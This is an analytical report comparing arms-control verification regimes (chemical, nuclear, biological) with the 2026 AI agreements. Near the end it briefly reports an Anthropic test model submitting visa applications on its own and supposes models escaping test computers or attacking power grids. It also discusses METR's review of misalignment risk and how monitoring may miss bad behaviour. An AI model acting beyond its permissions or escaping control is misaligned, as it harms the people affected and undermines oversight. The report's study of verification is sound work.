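Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives any member the right to demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. The requesting state sends its demand to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the country and the point of entry, describe the site and the suspected violation, and give the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until the OPCW needs it to notify the host.

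The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it judges the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51. An accused state with a few allies might well block an inspection under that treaty, but can do little to stop one under the chemical convention.

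*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets the following deadlines for an undeclared site.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
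| 36 hours after arrival | The host has taken the team to the site, where inspectors begin to watch the exits |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the team inside the requested boundary |
| 84 hours after the inspection starts | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Before entry, the host and inspectors can argue at the site for up to 72 hours about where its boundary runs. Including the advance notice, the host could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in, compared with about 39 hours for most declared sites. While they wait, inspectors can take air and soil samples in a strip around the boundary and examine vehicles that leave, but they may not search people or private cars.

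Once inside, the team negotiates what it may see under the rules of managed access. The host may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and in exceptional cases may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site, but it must allow as much access as its constitution permits. The requesting state may propose an observer, and if the host refuses the observer, the team records the refusal in its final report. The team sends in preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to its base and the final report within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the requesting state did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

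The same timetable would work much less well at a data centre. Making nerve agent leaves traces in pipes and soil that a clean-up crew may miss in five days. An operator could erase computer logs in minutes and send a model's weights out over a cable, unseen by anyone watching the gate. Thousands of chips are harder to move, so the delay would undermine a count of the chips less than a check on what they had been running.

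### Why nobody has asked for one

No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. One explanation is that the threat of inspection has deterred violations. John Bolton, then the senior American arms control official, called these inspections a deterrent in a January 2002 speech. But the United States was then repeatedly accusing Iran of violating the convention and had not requested an inspection there. Cuba had accused the United States of a violation at its Guantanamo Bay base and had not requested one either.

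Tucker mentions political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear of retaliation as reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A state has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal a satellite's abilities or an informant's identity. The accused government can respond by asking to inspect one of the accuser's military laboratories. Tucker also thought inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than a filled chemical shell. The accuser would then have to defend its public accusation with an ambiguous report. Members can avoid these problems by asking the other state for an explanation, which it must give within ten days.

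In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. One target, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, was already under inspection twice a year by order of the Executive Council, and the two most recent visits had found nothing suspicious. But these visits were a poor test. The OPCW had announced the first for 29 January 2017, but Syria postponed it over security. Inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice and did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given much less warning, but the inspectors would still have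 depended on the Syrian government for safe passage through a war, and a clean result would have helped that government deny the allegations.

Syria also counts against the deterrence explanation. Its government joined the convention in 2013, knew that any other member could demand to see any building, and kept undeclared weapons anyway. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred other states, but there is no way to tell. Disuse also means that the procedure has been tested only in exercises. Several countries have held them, but Tucker noted that they involved teams of about ten people, and a large industrial or military site could require many more.

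### Syria's declaration and its gaps

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, but then agreed with Russia on an alternative in which President Bashar al-Assad's government would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. By mid-2014 an international operation had shipped the chemicals out of the country for destruction, and inspectors later confirmed that all 27 facilities were gone.

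The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients in some places where Syria had declared no such work. Syria often changed its account when the team asked about a discrepancy, and by 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Director-General's report for May, lists 26 issues that the Secretariat has raised since 2014, of which 7 were resolved. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

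Chemical attacks continued. In April 2014 the Director-General and the Syrian foreign ministry agreed on a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical but not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. By 2016, The Century Foundation, an American research institute, reported, it had concluded that government forces had carried out at least three chlorine attacks. The investigation also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, and its work ended that November.

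### New powers by vote

In June 2018, at a special session that Britain had called for, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a power that the Security Council had let lapse. They could not realistically amend the convention, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. But their Conference can decide other matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting when it fails to reach consensus.

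The resulting Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. If the air force did use sarin, Syria's declaration had been incomplete, because Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin by 2014. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all its remaining weapons, and to resolve the open issues, but Syria did none of this.

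In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. It was the first time the OPCW had penalised a member in this way, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Article XII of the convention had always allowed such a suspension. Syria remained bound by all its obligations, including the duty to admit inspectors. The penalty did not get Syria to complete its declaration while Assad stayed in power.

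Russia objected that attributing attacks was a matter for the Security Council, and that the 2018 vote had in effect amended the convention without following the amendment procedure. Supporters answered that the Conference can take measures to ensure compliance, and that the verification annex already tells inspectors who investigate an attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. This reading is reasonable, although identifying a weapon's origin does not necessarily establish who used it. The votes divided the members. Fewer than half of the 193 members voted for the 2018 decision, and fewer than half voted for the suspension, but both passed because abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority.

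Unease spread beyond Syria's allies. In November 2023 the Conference adopted another decision on the threat of chemical weapons use, and Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. The following month the UAE Mission to the UN called the decision unprecedented and urged the organisation to keep to technical work and consensus. Russia's Mission to the UN still complains of "mistrust and politicization" around the OPCW's work. An AI agreement that let a majority add new checks could keep up with the technology better than one that required unanimity, but powerful states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them.

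### Since the fall of Assad

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. The Secretariat had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. From March 2025 to May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected 37 boxes of documents. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government's cooperation allowed inspectors to find, in a little over a year, weapons they had not uncovered in a decade of asking questions.

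Cooperation did not remove every difficulty. The OPCW reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Threats of violence forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in spring 2026. The new officials also had to declare a programme that their enemies had built and hidden, and they often did not know where everything was. South Africa was in a much better position in 1991, because the state that declared the uranium had also produced it and kept the records.

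Syria added newly discovered facilities and munitions to its declaration on 15 June 2026. Under the 2021 decision, it could recover its rights only after the Director-General confirmed that it had completed every measure demanded in 2020. It had completed none of them in late May, and 19 issues were still open at the end of June. But in November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress, and declared that this would not set a precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. DW reported that 67 states had sponsored the decision and that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances".

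Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that the decision did not certify the declaration as complete. He regards the decision as recognition of real cooperation. It was hard to justify punishing the new government for its predecessor's secrecy while it was opening sites and handing over records. Still, the members had set a strict condition for lifting a penalty and then bypassed it, and another suspended state may ask for the same treatment despite the clause about precedent.

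The OPCW has begun to verify the destruction of what it found. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that its teams confirmed in August that 42 undeclared aerial bombs had been destroyed. Syria announced on 26 November that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report for the state news agency. Old munitions are dangerous to store, but they are also evidence against the people who ordered the attacks. Abdulghany wants inspectors to document each site and preserve samples before anything is destroyed, so that prosecutors can still use them.

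## Missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention: strong verification and none

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. In 1987 each agreed to let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories and watch the gate. Both agreements covered weapons that could kill millions of people, so danger alone cannot explain why only one provided for inspectors.

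### Data, satellites and monitors at the gate

The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited in 1988 to check the lists. They later watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that sites had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quotas for these visits as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 for each side. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because the treaty banned the whole class, any such missile found after that would have been a violation.

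The Soviet plant at Votkinsk needed closer watching because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the American mission there, which lasted 13 years and then continued under the next treaty. Satellites could not see inside a closed canister, so the Americans checked every vehicle leaving the plant that was big enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray part of a canister to identify the missile, and could ask the plant to open as many as eight canisters a year. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch on a factory in Magna, Utah.

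Even this limited view caused arguments. In March 1990 the Votkinsk plant shipped several missiles without letting the Americans scan them, because the two governments still disagreed about how to use the X-ray machine. Such disputes went to a joint commission in Geneva. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, records that monitoring at the two factories was a major topic in the commission's first 18 months.

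START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, applied the same methods to long-range missiles and bombers. It set limits instead of banning a whole class, so each side needed an accurate count of the other's remaining weapons. Each side had to leave mobile launchers in the open for satellites to photograph if the other asked. Both sides also shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

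New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They exchanged full lists of their strategic weapons twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, and every missile had its own identification number. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. An inspection team announced its arrival 32 hours ahead but named the base only after landing, and the host then had an hour to stop moving missiles there. At the base, the host said how many warheads each missile carried, and the team chose one missile to check. The host opened the missile's nose but kept the warheads covered, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

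A small sample like this can catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a country put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors opened one missile at random on each of ten visits. They would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9^10). If the country cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The treaty's negotiators could accept that, because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of 1,550. An AI agreement might need a better chance of catching small violations if a single undeclared training run could matter.

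### How the inspections stopped

INF inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, long after both sides had destroyed their declared missiles. From 2013 the United States complained that Russia had tested a new cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. By then neither side had the right to inspect the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

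Inspections under New START stopped while the treaty's limits still applied. The United States and Russia agreed to halt them in 2020 because of the pandemic. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the American security organisation NTI, says that the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

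The loss mattered most for warheads. In three consecutive annual reports, the US State Department said it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. It saw no large-scale breach, but judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that judgement came from national technical means. Without inspections, the United States could therefore still suspect a breach, but could not confirm it or rule it out.

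New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, but the two governments reached no agreement in time. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that a new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). China refuses to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), contains no limits or verification. The leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*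 (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the three countries will admit each other's inspectors soon. One of its researchers has proposed "cooperative technical means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. This could work for missile silos, but satellites alone would not be enough for data centres.

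### What seismologists could settle

Better science sometimes brings governments closer together. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States asked for seven inspections a year, down from about 20 earlier, partly because American research had found fewer Soviet earthquakes that looked like explosions, which left fewer doubtful events to inspect. The remaining gap between seven and the Soviet offer of three had more to do with politics. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already accepted about three, while President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of a suspicious Senate. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five might not have produced a ban.

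In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a group of scientific experts, with members from both Cold War blocs, to work out how countries could share earthquake data. The group kept working through years when nobody was negotiating a test ban, and held large trials from 1984. When governments negotiated a full ban between 1994 and 1996, they could adopt a monitoring system that scientists had already tried out. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Until they do, no country can demand an on-site inspection under it.

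The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with the narrower problem of measuring the size of underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected Soviet violations. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its shock waves, which also depends on the surrounding rock. A 150-kiloton test registered at about magnitude 6.1 at the main Soviet site and about 5.7 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada scale to the Soviet test would have estimated it at more than 400 kilotons.

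To check their methods, each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions from close by, first in Nevada in August 1988 and then in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and worked out the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Scientists could compare this figure with the seismic estimate. In 1990 the two governments agreed new verification rules and ratified the treaty, 16 years after signing it.

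At the summit where they signed the INF Treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed to hold the experiment, so the political opening came before the measurements. The measurements gave negotiators and senators firmer evidence than competing theories about rock. Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange of verification experts. The seismologists' work supports that advice, although their most complete system was built for a treaty that is still not in force.

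### Why nobody inspects biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The American government had concluded by 1969 that biological weapons had little military use, and it thought a ban was worth having even without inspections, which the Soviet Union would have refused. The Soviet Union then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

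Biology is also hard to inspect. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a laboratory seeking a treatment for anthrax must grow it. Inspectors cannot track quantities of bacteria as they do plutonium, because a few cells can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days and staff can sterilise the equipment afterwards. Samples would reveal what a laboratory was growing, but they might also give away a company's valuable strain of bacteria. Inspectors can count the chips in an AI data centre much as they count missiles, but lawful and forbidden computing use the same machines, just as vaccine and weapons production can use the same fermenters.

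Since 1987 members have instead sent yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on topics such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants. Nobody verifies them, and a country that sends nothing faces no penalty. CBW Events (2025), a news service that follows the talks, gave a provisional total of 117 reports for 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row, but more than a third of members had still not sent one.

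### The rejected protocol

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. Under one draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the body that held the talks, each member would have submitted a declaration within 60 days. Both the number and the rest of the sentence were in square brackets, which meant that governments had not agreed on them. In 2001 the chairman produced a cleaner compromise text. Members would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have visited some of these at random, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

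In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the chairman's text and said that no redrafting could fix it. The first American objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats, who could work in small undeclared laboratories or pass off weapons work as legitimate research. Supporters, including European allies, replied that the visits were meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive and to add to what intelligence agencies already knew, not to give certainty. Some supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had pushed for weaker inspections and were now objecting to the result.

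The United States also feared that visits would expose its biodefence secrets and the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. Supporters answered that hosts could limit what visitors saw, as they already did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to restrict export controls, and American officials thought it would weaken them. Supporters replied that the chairman's text left each government free to refuse an export.

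That September *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, Pentagon contractors bought ordinary commercial equipment, built a small germ factory in Nevada and tested it with harmless bacteria. The project supported the first American objection by showing how easily a country could hide a small plant. It also suggested that the United States had secrets it did not want visitors to see. Even so, the protocol would have given other countries some way to check declared laboratories, and the United States offered no comparable inspections in its place. In December 2001 it asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

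### The working group in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work that year, and Arms Control Today (2024) counts the accusations among the events that revived interest in verification. The working group's mandate includes "possible legally binding measures", but the group can adopt recommendations only by consensus.

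By the end of August 2026, negotiators had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because any government can withdraw its consent until the members adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, delegations reopened passages they had already accepted in private. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Members still disagreed about export controls, as they had in 2001.

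Members had settled almost all the points on verification, but those points only list what a further working group might discuss. If the report succeeds, members will get more talks on verification but no inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that failure could send them back to their 2021 position. In a message to the last scheduled session, which opened on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported.

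### Scoring the treaties

Wan and colleagues, working with a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, tried to measure such differences. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections are automatic, what the agreement provides on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

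| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored very low despite the danger of the weapons it covers. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory, scored above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both superpowers had the incentive and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

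The scores depend partly on the weights. Wan and colleagues give a weight of 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic inspections and phase coverage. They give the other two variables less weight because, in their view, these describe institutions and do not directly verify anything. Their online tool lets users adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

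If the score is an ordinary weighted average, the published figures fit a total weight of 8.5, which leaves 1.5 for independence and national technical means together. If START I gets no marks for independent inspectors, because the two sides inspected each other, and the Iran deal gets full marks, because the IAEA carried out the inspections, adding 1.25 to the weight for independence would lower START I to about 51 and raise the Iran deal to about 55. The order near the top is therefore sensitive to the weights. The biological convention would stay near the bottom under most weightings, since it has no inspectors and gives no one a right of entry.

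The Antarctic Treaty's low score is harder to accept, because its members can send observers to any station on the continent at any time, which is freer access than either superpower allowed at its missile bases. Detailed procedures seem to raise a treaty's score more than a broad right to inspect does. The index also rates only what a treaty provides for, so New START's 56.84 doesn't reflect its last three years, when there were no inspections.

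History partly supports the political explanation. When the superpowers first limited long-range missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites alone. Missiles were no less dangerous then than in 1987, but Gorbachev was willing to admit inspectors, unlike earlier Soviet leaders. Symmetry explains less, because the Iran deal scores almost as high as the INF Treaty even though inspectors checked only Iran, which accepted them in return for sanctions relief. The study has no variable for politics, so its explanation is an interpretation of the scores, not a measured result.

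Verification also depends on how easily inspectors can see and count a weapon. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, while germs are tiny and laboratories have many uses. This is only part of the explanation, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted inspections even though chemical plants also have civilian uses. Chemical weapons are easier to verify than biological ones, however, since a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material. The chemical convention also counts against the study's claim that agreements among many countries produce weaker verification. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, based on 99 verification mechanisms, found that international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while rival states that inspect each other look more closely at particular items. International bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in its data set, although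 they run only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms.

For advanced AI, Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events are more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already file reports, so most of the assurance an AI agreement could add would have to come from the checks. The parties would need to agree in advance which events trigger a check and who may then enter a data centre.

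## The AI agreements of 2026: what is promised and who checks

Companies and governments signed three agreements on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. Like members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties mostly report on themselves. Only one agreement firmly commits its signatories to an outside check, and under it each company hires its own checker.

| | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | US–China dialogue and channel |
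|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 26 September |
| Parties | President Trump and the leaders of six American companies | Nine governments and nine companies | The two governments |
| Main promise | Internal controls on the most capable models | Common evaluation methods, disclosure of risks, ways to shut models down | Talks about AI, and a line for discussing incidents |
| Who receives reports | A committee of the company's own board | The public, for findings that are not sensitive | The other government |
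| Who checks | An auditor hired by the company | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nobody |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its title from the Trump administration's name for all AI, "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though the White House's later statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

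Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the four things each company promises, almost in the accord's own words. The company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and oversee the fixes. The accord names no other recipient, so a customer or a foreign government would learn what the auditor found only if the company chose to publish it.

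The promises had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, says only that the companies "will aim" to convene the board committee by the same day. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due to start a month before the internal standards they would presumably apply are due.

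The accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can turn down an individual inspector but cannot pick the inspectorate, pay it and set its terms.

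A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The text states that governments may later turn its steps into law.

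Separately, the administration's new AI task force told companies in October to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it at once. Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called this a rare attempt to exert more power over the industry. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. An incident system would bring the government more declarations, but only about problems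 that companies noticed and chose to report.

A government body with technical staff could check those reports, and the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. China would have treated the centre's findings as the American government's anyway, so the change matters more to Americans who wanted a technical judgement made with some independence from the president who signed the accord.

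### What METR could and could not confirm

One outside review from the same autumn gives an idea of what an auditor might achieve. Anthropic had declared in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

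METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though it disagreed with part of Anthropic's case. It agreed mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to keep models aligned. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

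But METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. One reason for doubt is that a company's monitoring may miss bad behaviour. Its records would then look much the same whether the risk was low or high, and a reviewer who relied on them would miss the behaviour too.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a review would conclude "low risk" 95 times in 100 when the risk really is low, and 70 times in 100 when it is high. A reader who initially thought low risk was 50 per cent likely should raise that only to about 58 per cent after a "low risk" finding (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)). If the review would miss a high risk only 10 times in 100, the same finding would justify about 90 per cent. A verifier therefore needs to know how often a check would fail, as well as what it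 found. Nuclear inspectors can calculate this for a plutonium plant from the errors of their instruments, but nobody can yet do the same for checks of a model's intentions.

METR's agreement with the claim will also soon be out of date, because it rested mostly on what the models could not do, and stronger models will weaken that argument. The review came out about three months after the date the claim referred to, a long time at the current pace of AI development. An auditor under the White House Accord would need to repeat the work for each important new model, but the accord sets no schedule for this.

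### The Paris Declaration

The nine governments that signed in Paris were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on Government.nl, makes a stronger promise in one paragraph than in another. In the stronger one, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation, which appears to provide a second layer of checks. The paragraph on developers is much looser. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the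 risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that excluding them is its existing practice. The stricter paragraph also has little effect in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This would make it easier to compare declarations, which is often difficult with the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. The wording on serious incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a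 cooperation mechanism would help.

The whistleblower clause may be the most useful one for a verifier. Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee may know about a model that the company has withheld from evaluators. But the declaration sets no deadline for these channels or for anything else, and creates no body to track who has done what.

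### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China reached their agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Both governments announced the incident channel, but CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), describes the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promises another exchange by November. It does not define an incident, though at talks before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

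Without a definition of what must be reported, neither side can accuse the other of failing to report. It is unclear, for example, whether China would have to tell the United States about a model that escaped from a test computer and that its developers caught within an hour, or whether the United States would have to tell China that someone had copied an American company's weights. The channel may still be worth having. If a runaway model attacked a foreign power grid, a quick and believable explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. But the victim could not check the explanation and would have to decide under pressure whether to believe it.

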